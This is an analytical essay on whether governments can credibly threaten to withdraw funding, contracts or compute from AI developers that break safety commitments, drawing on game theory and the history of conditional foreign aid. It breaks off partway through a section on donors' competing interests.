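# Can governments credibly use funding, contracts and computing power to hold AI developers to safety commitments?

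## Grants, contracts and computing power as levers on AI developers

Governments fund AI developers, buy from them and help them obtain computing power, and they can attach safety conditions to any of these. Enforcing those conditions can be difficult. Suppose that a defence ministry uses a company's AI model every day to sort intelligence reports. The company has promised to finish a set of safety tests before it releases a new model, and the contract lets the ministry cancel if the company breaks that promise. The company then releases the model with the tests unfinished. Cancelling would leave the ministry's analysts without a tool they rely on, perhaps for months while a replacement is cleared for secret work. It might make developers take later promises more seriously, but much of that benefit would go to people outside the ministry. The ministry may well complain, accept an apology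 and keep paying. If the company expected this, the clause gave it little reason to finish the tests.

The general question is whether a government can make a believable threat to withdraw money, contracts or computing power from developers that break safety commitments, and whether such a threat would change what developers do. The funder is whoever provides the money, contract or computing power, and is also a buyer if it purchases something. Conditionality means making money or access depend on what the recipient does. A cut-off is the withdrawal of money, a contract or access because the recipient did not meet a condition. A threat is credible if its maker would still choose to carry it out when the time came, an idea formalized in game theory. The recipients of most interest are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic,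 which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### What developers promise

A safety commitment is a developer's promise about testing, securing, limiting or pausing its models. A current example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the tests it ran, the safeguards in place and why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not assess whether the outcomes were safe.

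A contract could refer to promises that have dates and documents attached, but other parts of the policy are softer. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals and "not hard commitments", and it says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry on its own.

Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that appoints four of the seven directors, and the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Some changes have been large. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay only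 in certain scenarios, for instance when it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. A funder that makes payment depend on "the developer's safety policy" therefore has to specify which version it means, or the developer can cure a breach by changing the policy.

Anthropic (2026) lists several ways in which it fell short of its safety policy during the policy's first year. It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that the risk was minimal, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. A sensible government would not cancel a contract over a three-day delay. But many breaches may be similarly small, self-reported and reasonably explained,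 so a funder that acts only on flagrant breaches could wait a long time before enforcing anything.

### Money, purchases and compute

A government has three levers of this kind, and they differ in what the government itself gives up when it pulls them.

Governments usually provide funding through grants, which pay for work of public value, such as research on how to test AI models, without acquiring goods or services for the government's own use. Subsidies and cheap loans work in much the same way. A government that stops a grant loses whatever the research would have produced, but its own offices keep running as before.

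The Federal Acquisition Regulation (1995) defined a contract as a mutually binding relationship in which the seller must provide supplies or services and the buyer must pay for them. Because the government uses what it buys, ending a procurement contract hurts both sides and may hurt the government more.

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A government can supply it directly, by giving a developer time on a publicly owned supercomputer, or help indirectly, by leasing land for a data centre, speeding up a grid connection or licensing the export of chips. Training a frontier model takes a lot of compute over a long period, so losing access partway could stop a project, whereas losing one customer would not. But a government cannot easily take back help it has already given, so it loses much of the bargaining power that came with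 the land and grid connection once the data centre is running.

Regulation reaches further than all three levers because it binds firms whether or not they deal with the government. A conditional grant or contract cannot bind a developer that wants nothing from the government. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, makes this point in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) about the American military's use of AI, for which agreements with individual companies increasingly set the rules. These agreements bind only the parties who signed them and, Tillipman adds, lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute. The distinction is less sharp for compute, since requiring chip exporters to hold a licence is regulation, but the terms of a particular licence can work much like conditions in a contract.

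A buyer that punishes a software company by canceling its contract loses the use of the software, whereas a regulator can fine the company and keep using it. Most of the difficulty with using purchases as a lever follows from this loss.

Anthropic's chief executive has argued for AI legislation and set out principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, these include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, and regulators with the power to block commercial releases and even internal training where they judge the risk unacceptable. A purchase contract with one company could not restrict a rival's internal training. The case for using contracts anyway is that a government can write one without waiting for a legislature. Voluntary promises can also become legal duties later.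 GovAI counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws that drew on developers' own frameworks.

### How the US government buys AI

Much of the evidence on AI contracts comes from the United States, where the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. It supplies default contract clauses and a procedure for disputes. These defaults are changing. In June, the White House budget office announced proposed rules as part of a rewrite of the FAR, with two more packages to follow (OMB, 2026).

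An agency's ability to add safety conditions to an AI contract depends on how it buys. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman describes the main routes. The most common is to buy AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the FAR, which starts from the vendor's standard terms and limits the government's power to impose requirements beyond what is customary in the market. Many agencies get AI as an add-on to office software they already license, and would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the AI terms. Others order from a master agreement negotiated by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, and have little authority to change it. Part 15 of the FAR leaves the most room for tailored terms, but it is slow, so agencies in a hurry tend to avoid it. Agencies that use the faster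 routes therefore start with little say over testing, audits or disclosure.

Agencies use "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), for research, prototypes and some production. The terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. In 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agency could include a detailed testing condition with a schedule of penalties if the developer accepted it. If the agreement omits such a condition, no default clause takes its place.

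Termination for convenience is the government's right to end a contract when doing so serves its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The US Congressional Research Service (2015) found that courts and contract appeals boards interpret that interest broadly. They have accepted grounds such as a contractor's refusal to agree to a contract change, doubts about whether the contract should continue, and a deteriorated business relationship. The right can apply even if the contract does not mention it.

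An agency that wanted to drop a developer over a broken testing promise would therefore seldom lack legal grounds under a FAR contract, even one without a safety clause. If it hesitates, the reason is more likely to be practical. But a threat to terminate gives a developer a reason to comply only if complying makes termination less likely, and under such a broad right a developer that keeps all its promises can still lose the contract. Under an "other transaction" agreement, the parties again negotiate their termination rights.

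A prime contractor deals directly with the government, and a subcontractor supplies the prime contractor. A developer can be both at once. Anthropic had a direct two-year agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025, while the software company Palantir supplied Claude to classified networks as part of its Maven Smart System. Tillipman notes that when a model is part of another company's product, a separate commercial agreement between the two companies may govern its use. A safety condition then applies to the developer only if the prime contractor passes it on. The government must also get the prime contractor to rebuild part of its product if it wants to cut the developer off.

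### Four questions about any threat to stop

People often speak of a government's "leverage" over a company as one quantity. It helps to break it into four questions:

- Can the funder do without the recipient?
- Does the recipient need the funder?
- Does the funder want the condition enforced?
- Can the funder detect a breach?

The credibility of a government's threat to withdraw support from an AI developer depends on how easily the government can do without the developer and how much it wants the safety condition enforced. Whether a credible threat works depends on how much the developer needs the support and how well the government can detect a breach. A government can do well on one pair of factors and badly on the other.

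A funder's dependence on a recipient is how much the funder would lose if the relationship ended, given its alternatives. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report from early 2026 that American commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. According to the report, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement. A buyer this dependent would find it hard to threaten to leave immediately over a missed test. But dependence can fall as rival models improve and a ministry learns to run more than one.

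The pressure on a recipient depends on its stake, meaning everything it would lose in a cut-off, including business lost indirectly. The direct sums can look tiny. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 and another $26 billion in a private placement. The $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement is about a fifth of one per cent of that total. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because capital raised is not yearly income, and it leaves out other customers who might follow the government's lead. Still, a company that can raise such sums will not change its testing schedule for the direct payments alone.

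A government can be willing to cut off an AI developer without having any interest in enforcing the developer's safety commitments, such as promises about testing. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term within 180 days. Such a term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own usage restrictions prohibit it. The department then excluded Anthropic for refusing to drop two such restrictions.

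Detecting a broken commitment depends heavily on what the developer lets outsiders see. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case involving Anthropic, whose policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. A ministry with only the public report would have known less than METR did. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, a day after publishing its view that its newest released model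 had not. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, so a funder that wanted to hold Anthropic to that promise would first have to work out which of the two judgments counted.

Even when the facts are public, people can disagree about whether a developer has broken its word. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that evaluators would see unreleased models, source code and training data according to what each needed, and that OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under a White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good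 Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and thought it plausible that they satisfied the accord, but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge. If a ministry had made payment depend on "embedded evaluators", it would now have to decide whether these agreements kept the promise.

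## When a threat to stop paying is credible

If the ministry decides that a developer has broken its promise, it still has to choose whether to stop paying. The developer guessed what the ministry would choose when deciding whether to comply. The ministry first announces a condition, the developer complies or breaches, and the ministry then keeps paying or stops. Game theorists solve such a sequence backwards, first working out what the last mover would do in each situation it might face, and then what the earlier mover would do knowing that.

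### Solving the sequence backwards

A funder facing a breach compares carrying on with stopping. Let v be the worth to the funder of carrying on with a recipient in breach. Let w be the worth of stopping, which is the value of the best replacement less the costs of switching to it. Stopping may also bring a later benefit, because recipients who see the funder act may take its next condition more seriously. Let D be the value of that future compliance. The threat is credible if

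w + D > v

A sternly worded announcement or clause does not make the threat more credible unless it changes one of the three terms in this inequality.

Suppose the ministry values its current AI model at 100 even after the breach. A rival model would be worth 90, but retraining staff and getting it cleared for secret work would cost 20, so w is 70. The ministry values the future compliance it would gain at 10.

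| Situation | v | w | D | w + D | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good replacement, breach matters little | 100 | 70 | 10 | 80 | No |
| Second supplier ready to take over | 100 | 95 | 10 | 105 | Yes |
| No good replacement, breach matters a lot | 75 | 70 | 10 | 80 | Yes |

In the second row, the ministry has a supplier it can switch to cheaply. In the third, its alternative is no better than in the first, but it minds the breach enough that the model is worth only 75 to it. A funder that depends heavily on the recipient can therefore still make a credible threat if it cares enough about the condition.

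The size of the breach matters for the same reason. With w at 70 and D at 10, the ministry will tolerate any breach that leaves v above 80. According to a ProMarket article on the history of his ideas, the economist James Buchanan saw a similar pattern in property rights. Owners do not enforce their rights when enforcement costs more than the violation, so smaller violations go unchallenged. A developer that finishes its evaluations three days late is well below the level at which the ministry would act.

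The recipient moves earlier and has its own calculation. Let q be the chance it gives to a cut-off if it breaches, L its stake and c the cost of complying, such as the sales it loses by delaying a release. It complies if

qL > c

Suppose a recipient would lose L = 50 if it were cut off and would save c = 20 by breaching its commitments. It complies only if q, the probability that a breach leads to a cut-off, is above 0.4. At q = 0.3, it expects to lose 15 by breaching and saves 20, so it breaches. If c is larger than L, even a certain cut-off will not change its behaviour.

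The funder can act only on breaches it detects, so q is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the funder then acts. If the ministry detects half of all breaches and acts on 70 per cent of those, q is 0.35 and the developer breaches. If it acts on 90 per cent of them, q is 0.45 and the developer complies.

A developer that knew v, w and D exactly would know whether the ministry would stop paying, but it usually has to estimate them. Suppose it knows that v is 100 and D is 10, and thinks w is equally likely to be anywhere between 70 and 100. The ministry would stop paying only if w were above 90, a one-in-three chance, so the developer breaches even if detection is certain. Now suppose the ministry successfully tries out a rival's model, and the developer revises its range for w to between 80 and 110. The chance of a cut-off rises to two in three and the developer complies,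 even though the ministry has said nothing new about the condition.

### Why stopping is often the worse choice

Several concepts in economics and sociology describe situations in which w + D is less than v. Writers sometimes use them interchangeably, but they concern different terms in the test.

The most general problem is time inconsistency, where a plan is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy consistent if each period's choice is the best one available, taking past decisions as given and assuming that policymakers will choose the same way in future. They show that the best overall plan is often not consistent. In one of their examples, society would be better off without houses on a flood plain, but the government would build dams and levees to protect any houses built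 there. If people believed that the government would never do this, they would live elsewhere. They know that it would, so they build on the flood plain unless a law forbids it, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

In their two-period model, x₁ is what people do in the first period and π₂ is the policy the government chooses in the second. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. A government choosing the best plan at the start would account for this effect, ∂x₁/∂π₂, and its consequences. A government choosing afresh in the second period ignores the effect because people have already acted. The two choices are the same only if expectations of π₂ do not influence x₁, or if the resulting change in x₁ does not affect social welfare.

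For a funder, x₁ is the recipient's compliance and π₂ is the funding cut-off. The threat of a cut-off is useful because it may prevent a breach. Once the breach has happened, that benefit is gone, so neither v nor w includes it. Only D, the cut-off's effect on later compliance, can replace it.

This can happen even when policymakers are farsighted and everyone has the same aims. Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who considers the whole future, and they attribute the bad result to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers consider their effect on earlier decisions. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households. A ministry in which every official wants the safety tests done could still pay for a model that hasn't had them.

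The Samaritan's dilemma is narrower. A helper who cares about the recipient cannot bring itself to refuse help, and the recipient acts on that knowledge. Buchanan, in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), described it with a small game whose payoffs run from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, reproduces them (the giver's payoff comes first in each cell):

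| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Giver helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Giver refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The giver is better off helping, whatever the recipient does. If the recipient works less, for example, the giver's payoff is 3 from helping and 1 from not helping. The recipient can therefore count on the help, so it works less and gets its best outcome.

Buchanan called this the active version. In his passive version, the giver would rather not help a recipient who is already working, so the recipient may work less to attract help. A government that offered security grants only to developers with poor security could create this incentive.

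Economists usually explain the dilemma by the helper's altruism. *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, a paper on Buchanan's model, points out that Buchanan assumed nothing about the helper's motives. It argues that an altruistic helper faces the dilemma only if it also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing back, since otherwise it would be content to keep paying. The narrower, altruistic sense is still more useful here because it distinguishes a funder that wants to protect the recipient from one that merely needs what the recipient supplies.

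Kumar (2014), in *Samaritan's Dilemma, Time-Inconsistency and Foreign Aid*, reviews models in which the donor's welfare includes a fraction of the recipient's, so punishing the recipient also hurts the donor. In the simplest model, the recipient chooses how much to save, and then the donor decides how much aid to give. Saving more reduces the aid, so the recipient saves too little. Both would be better off if the donor could fix the same amount of aid in advance. Jakob Svensson's model of aid to governments is based on a similar conflict between caring about the poor and enforcing conditions.

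In the credibility test, a funder that cares about the developer's losses has to subtract λL from w. In the case with a second supplier, w + D was 105 and v was 100. If the government counts a fifth of the developer's loss as its own, perhaps because it regards the company as a national asset, a stake of 50 lowers the value of stopping from 105 to 95, and the threat is no longer credible. Raising L puts more pressure on a developer that believes the threat, but it also makes a sympathetic government less likely to carry it out.

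Sescon argues that the dilemma arises when help substitutes for the recipient's own effort, but not when it complements that effort. In his illustration, a farmer who works four hours a day cuts back to two if given more food than his family needs to make up its shortfall, but works eight if given equipment and training that make his spare land worth farming. In his data from Philippine households, gifts and transfers appear to reduce work hours overall, though he finds signs that the two rise together among people who work long hours. By the same reasoning, cash for a developer's general budget could replace money it would have spent on safety, whereas specialist testing equipment might lead it to test more.

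Hold-up can occur, even without sympathy, when one side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. Klein, Crawford and Alchian, in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), give the example of a publisher that pays $5,500 a day to use a printing press for which the next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500, extracting nearly $2,000 a day, and the owner will still accept. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), described how many bidders may compete for the initial contract, but the winner's specialised investments and experience leave buyer and seller dealing only with each other at renewal.

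A ministry that builds its software, training and security approvals around one AI model is in the press owner's position. Its investment raises the value of staying and the cost of switching, which widens the gap between v and w. Hold-up can also work in the government's favour. A developer that has hired cleared staff and built a special version of its model for the military cannot easily use them to serve other customers, which raises L.

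The soft budget constraint is the expectation that someone will cover an organisation's losses. János Kornai developed the idea from socialist economies such as Hungary's, where the state habitually rescued loss-making firms. He argued that managers who expect a rescue have less reason to control costs. Dewatripont and Maskin, in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), showed that rescues can occur even if the lender cares only about profit. The lender cannot identify bad projects until it has made a first payment it cannot recover, and by then funding the project further can be more profitable than abandoning it.

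Suppose a government spends 60 on a computing project, then learns that it needs another 40 and will be worth 70 when finished. The government would not have started had it known the total cost would be 100. But now that the 60 is spent, finishing gains it 30 (70 minus the remaining 40) and abandoning the project gains it nothing, so v is 30 and w is zero. The soft budget constraint raises v, because only the remaining costs count against continuing. Unlike in hold-up, the government may have no special need for this particular developer, only an unfinished project that is worth completing.

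*Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), by the sociologist Richard Emerson, defines A's power over B as B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks with B's chances of getting it elsewhere. In the test, the gap between v and w measures the funder's dependence on the recipient, and L measures the recipient's dependence on the funder. If a government and a developer depend heavily on each other, a cut-off would badly hurt the developer, but the developer may still not expect one.

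### Sparing a recipient that complies

A threat also needs an assurance. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used the warning "one more step and I shoot", which can stop someone only if he also believes he won't be shot if he stops.

The recipient's inequality left this out by assuming that a compliant recipient keeps its money. Let r be the chance that it loses the money anyway. Complying then reduces the chance of a cut-off from q to r, and the recipient complies if

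(q − r)L > c

Suppose a developer would lose 50 if the government stopped paying (L), complying costs 20 (c), and the chance that the government stops paying after a breach is 0.6 (q). If the chance that it stops paying even when the developer complies (r) is 0.1, complying reduces the expected loss by 25 and is worth the cost. If r is 0.3, complying reduces it by only 15, so the developer breaches, even though the government is just as likely to stop paying after a breach. A government raises r when it drops suppliers for unrelated political reasons or adds a new demand whenever a company meets the last one. The broad right to terminate for convenience also raises r, unless officials are known to use it sparingly.

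Buchanan's payoffs show why the assurance matters to the funder as well. If the giver always refuses to help, the recipient works, but the giver gets 2, less than the 3 it gets from being exploited. If the giver could bind itself to help only those who work, the recipient would get 3 for working and 1 for not working, so it would work and the giver would get 4.

The assurance can itself be time inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott use patents as an example. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. A government choosing afresh each time would therefore never honour a patent, and inventors would expect this. Similarly, once a developer has paid for expensive tests, a government could be tempted to take the results and buy a cheaper model from someone else. Developers that foresee this have less reason to pay for the tests.

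### When repeated dealings help

Most governments expect to deal with AI developers more than once, and this is the usual reason for thinking that a threat could be credible even if carrying it out is costly. Suppose that a year of compliance is worth g to the funder, and that one cut-off would secure compliance in every later year. Let δ be the weight the funder gives to next year relative to this one, which reflects both its patience and the chance that the dealings continue. Then

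D = gδ / (1 − δ)

If v = 100 and w = 70, the threat is credible only if D exceeds 30. With g = 12, D is 48 when δ is 0.8, so the threat is credible. When δ is 0.6, D is 18 and the threat is not credible. The threat becomes credible when δ rises above about 0.71. An official who will move to another post next year, or a government close to an election, may use a much lower δ than the state as a whole should.

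Buchanan called the willingness to accept such a loss now for a later gain "strategic courage". According to the ProMarket article, he thought people had largely lost it because they compared only short-term losses and gains. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* adds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show strategic courage.

A known end date can undo the benefit of repetition. In the last year there is no future compliance to gain, so D is zero and a threat with w below v is not credible. The recipient will breach that year whatever happened before. Stopping payment in the second-to-last year therefore gains no future compliance either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. This reasoning requires a known last year.

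In *Aid and Fiscal Instability*, O'Connell, Adam and Buffie (2008) found the same weakness in a model of aid donors. A donor known to be leaving wants the recipient to spend its aid now, but has no credible way to stop it from saving half. A donor that will stay can discourage saving, because whatever the recipient saves reduces future aid by the same amount. Temporary donors therefore have a reason to pose as permanent ones. Recipients cannot tell the two apart, so they discount promises from both. AI developers may have similar doubts about a ministry with a two-year contract and no clear plans to renew it.

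A developer's uncertainty about a funder's motives can also help the funder. Two 1982 papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt about someone's motives can sustain a tough reputation even when the end date is known. If a developer thinks the ministry might cut it off on principle, a ministry without such principles may gain from acting as though it had them, at least until the end date is near.

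If the funder drops a recipient for good, D has to come from the effect on other recipients who see it happen. A research council with thousands of grant holders can influence many of them by punishing one. The Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements with four frontier developers, so punishing one could directly influence only three others, and each of them might think itself harder to replace. The other developers would also have to know why the government acted. If an agency ends a contract "for convenience" without mentioning the missed test, they may conclude that it wanted a lower price.

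Repetition also does not guarantee that developers will believe the funder. If they expect enforcement, a ministry that overlooks a breach damages its reputation for enforcement, so it has a reason to act. If they expect none, they may treat a single cut-off as an accident and carry on as before. D is then close to zero, so the ministry does not act, as the developers expected. The same ministry with the same suppliers could end up in either situation.

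### Why cut-offs are poor evidence about threats

If everyone knew all the terms of the test, and the funder could detect every breach, cut-offs would be rare. A recipient facing a credible threat would comply whenever it would lose more from a cut-off than from complying, and a recipient facing an empty threat would breach and keep its money. A cut-off in response to a breach means that the threat failed, usually because the recipient misjudged the funder, gambled on not being caught, could not comply, or preferred losing the money to complying.

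This creates a selection problem for anyone studying past cases. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants with the same safety condition. Ninety recipients comply and ten breach it, and the funder cuts off six of the ten but keeps paying the other four. A researcher who collects only cut-offs finds six cases where the threat failed to prevent a breach, and might conclude that threats never work. Collecting all ten breaches would show how credible the threat was, since the funder acted on it six times out of ten, but not how many recipients it deterred.

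Some or all of the ninety recipients that complied might have done so without any threat. To measure the threat's effect, a researcher would need similar grants without the condition, or a change in the funder's ability to stop paying that had nothing to do with the recipients' behaviour. If 70 out of 100 comparable recipients did the same safety work without the condition, the threat would account for roughly 20 of the 90. If no recipient was cut off, that could mean that everyone complied or that the funder never enforced the condition, and a researcher could tell which only from a record of breaches.

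Payment records also make it hard to tell punishment from delay. O'Connell and colleagues cite a 2005 study by a group of donors that gave budget support to African governments. It attributed about two-thirds of missed payments to recipients taking too long to meet administrative or policy conditions. Donors may have made some of those payments later, once the recipients met the conditions. Counting every missed payment as a cut-off would therefore overstate how often donors punished recipients, but counting only permanent cut-offs would miss cases in which a short delay was enough to bring about compliance.

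## Why aid donors keep paying governments that break their promises

Foreign aid donors have long attached conditions to their money and then had to decide whether to enforce them. The World Bank and other donors made structural adjustment loans to poor countries whose governments agreed to reforms, such as a smaller budget deficit or freer trade. The lender was to pay out the money in instalments, called tranches, as the reforms went ahead. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (Villanger, 2003) cites the World Bank's own 1992 finding that governments met only half of its conditions, although the Bank released nearly all of the money.

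A government in that position is about as likely to receive aid after breaking its promises as after keeping them, so the threat of losing aid gives it little reason to comply.

The recipients had plenty to lose, since aid averaged more than half of central government spending in fifty of the most aid-dependent countries between 1975 and 1995. Donors thought that aid without the reforms might be wasted. In *Company interests and foreign aid policy*, Villanger (2003) asks why donors who look powerful can't make recipients who look weak carry out the conditions. The economist Ravi Kanbur called this puzzle "the weakness of strength".

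### Ghana in 1992

Kanbur had seen the problem first-hand as the World Bank's representative in Ghana. A military government had run the country's adjustment programme, which ODI's *Adjustment in Africa* (1996) describes as one of Africa's first and most consistently pursued. But in 1992, the year Ghana held parliamentary elections on its way to multiparty democracy, the government refused to carry out the conditions for a World Bank loan. The Bank had to decide whether to release a tranche anyway.

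In the account Villanger quotes, Kanbur recalled a "steady stream" of business people, Ghanaian and foreign, who urged him to release the money with little attention to the conditions. Some feared that a sudden loss of funds would disrupt the whole economy. Others had contracts with the government and expected it to pay them late if the Bank and other donors withheld funds.

A further group had aid projects slowing down because the government could not pay its share of the costs, known as counterpart funds. Many project agreements fixed donor payments in proportion to the government's contribution. If donors put in four dollars for every government dollar, a $10 million shortfall from the government also holds up $40 million of donor money. A cut-off by one donor can therefore stall the projects of others, who then have their own reasons to want the dispute settled.

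The Bank released the tranche. Kanbur concluded that such pressure explains much of why conditions fail. The people pressing him stood to lose money within months. Holding firm in Ghana might have made other borrowers take the Bank's conditions more seriously, but that gain would have come later and mostly in other countries, so few people in Accra had a reason to argue for holding firm.

Villanger also suggests that a government aware of how this pressure works can choose to delay the payments that will hurt influential companies most. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the government is short of cash or using the companies for leverage. Kanbur's account does not establish that Ghana did this.

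A later World Bank evaluation found that Ghana's fiscal problems had returned and that inflation had flared up again between 1993 and 1995. This does not show that releasing the tranche caused these problems. The evaluation helps explain why cutting off funds looked dangerous. The public sector had led Ghana's recovery in the 1980s with outside help, and private investment had recently been only 4 per cent of GDP.

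### A donor that cares about the poor

Economists have worked out one explanation, altruism, in more detail than most others. *When is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (Svensson 1995; journal version 2000) models a donor that wants to reduce poverty in the recipient country but cannot bind itself in advance. The donor first sets its conditions. The government then chooses how much to reform, knowing that reform reduces poverty but takes effort or erodes its political support. Finally, the donor decides how much aid to give.

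This order is meant to favour the donor. A government that already had the money would have little reason to make an unpopular change, so donors wait to see the reform before they pay. But as Villanger points out, waiting lets the government choose how much to reform before the donor decides whether to pay.

At that last stage, aid does the most good where people are poorest, so an altruistic donor gives more when poverty is worse. The government foresees that reform will be burdensome and will also reduce its aid. In Svensson's model the government cares about poverty too, so it may still carry out some reforms, but fewer than it would if its aid did not shrink as poverty fell.

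Suppose a donor has 100 to divide between two poor countries, A and B, each with an income of 100. Reform raises a country's income by 40 and costs its government the equivalent of 25. The donor wants the two countries to end up as equal as possible. If neither reforms, each gets 50 and ends up with 150. If only A reforms, the donor gives 30 to A and 70 to B, and both end up with 170. Reform adds 40 to A's income but reduces its aid by 20, so A gains only 20, which is less than the 25 that reform costs its government.

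| A's result, after the cost of any reform | B reforms | B does not reform |
|---|---|---|
| A reforms | 165 | 145 |
| A does not reform | 170 | 150 |

A is better off by 5 if it does not reform, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so neither reforms and each gets 150, although each would have got 165 if both had reformed.

The donor could solve this by promising each country exactly 50. A country that reformed would then keep the full 40 it gained from reform. But if A reformed and B did not, A would have 190 and B would have 150, and the donor would want to move 20 from A to B. A threat to give B nothing would be a stronger incentive but even harder to carry out, because it would leave B with only 100.

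A later article, *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson 2006), describes the effect as an implicit tax on helping the poor, with a rate of 50 per cent in the example. It also repeats the story of a rebel leader who visited part of southern Sudan that had received a lot of food aid from the United Nations. The leader said the people there were great farmers but had not been farming because of the relief. This is one visitor's impression, but it matches the behaviour the model predicts.

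If donors pay mainly out of altruism, aid should rise when poverty gets worse, even if the recipient government's own choices made it worse. Donors should also find it easier to withhold money that benefits officials than money that feeds people or runs clinics. Altruism probably matters less when governments deal with AI companies, since few will sympathize with a developer's shareholders as aid agencies do with the rural poor, but the other explanations do not depend on sympathy.

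### Old loans and unspent budgets

A lender may keep paying so that the borrower can repay what it already owes. If a government owes a lender 30 this year and will default without a new loan of 25, refusing the loan means losing 30 immediately. Granting it costs less now and preserves the chance of being repaid later, even if the government has ignored every condition. This motive should be strongest when borrowers have high debts and bad policies, because they are the least able to repay on their own.

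Birdsall, Claessens and Diwan (2002), in *Policy Selectivity Forgone*, found that in African countries with high debts, owed largely to multilateral lenders such as the World Bank, donors made greater transfers when policies were bad. This was especially true of individual governments (bilateral donors). Many of the donors were therefore not the main creditors, which suggests that they were helping to prevent defaults on the multilateral lenders' loans. A government that had lent an AI developer money to build a data centre would have a similar reason to keep the developer solvent, but one that only bought its software would not.

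Officials may also pay because their organisation rewards them for spending. In many donor countries, the parliament or the head office decides how much each recipient should get, and an official decides later whether to release the money. Svensson points out that by then there is usually no other use for it. Withholding it therefore gains the donor little, even when the donor could easily do without the recipient.

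Unspent money can also harm the agency. A former chief economist of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, observed that boards and parliamentary committees notice unspent amounts and may cut the next year's allocation. By the time anyone evaluates a project, most of the people responsible for it have moved to other jobs. Only 2 per cent of respondents interviewed at Sida said that promotions depended on how well someone's past projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments made as much as 40 per cent of their yearly payments in the last two months of the year, compared with about 17 per cent if payments were spread evenly. Some division chiefs thought up their own projects at the end of the year to spend the money.

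Careful accounting does not necessarily stop donors from paying governments that break their promises. Kanbur (1999) argues in *A Framework For Thinking Through Reduced Aid Dependence in Africa* that donor agencies reward staff for transferring resources in a "safe" way, meaning that auditors can trace the money to an approved use. An official can satisfy the auditors without learning much about whether the government reformed.

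If donors keep paying mainly because they are under pressure to spend, their payments should be unrelated to reform and should cluster at the end of the budget year. Donors should also enforce their conditions better when officials can move withheld money to another recipient. Government departments that buy AI systems may face the same pressure if they lose any money they don't spend.

### Companies, allies and rival donors

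Donors also want things other than reform. Kanbur, Sandler and Morrison (1999), in *The Future of Development Assistance*, argue that most of the pressure on a donor's country manager has historically come from the donor's own side. Foreign ministries want to maintain normal relations with the recipient, which include aid. Interest groups lobby for particular projects. Research they cite found that being a former colony of a major donor mattered more for getting bilateral aid than good management did.

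Villanger shows how a recipient could exploit one such interest. In his simplest model, the recipient is going to build a power plant, and a company from the donor's country wants the contract. The company is also deciding where to locate some new activities, which the donor would like to keep at home.

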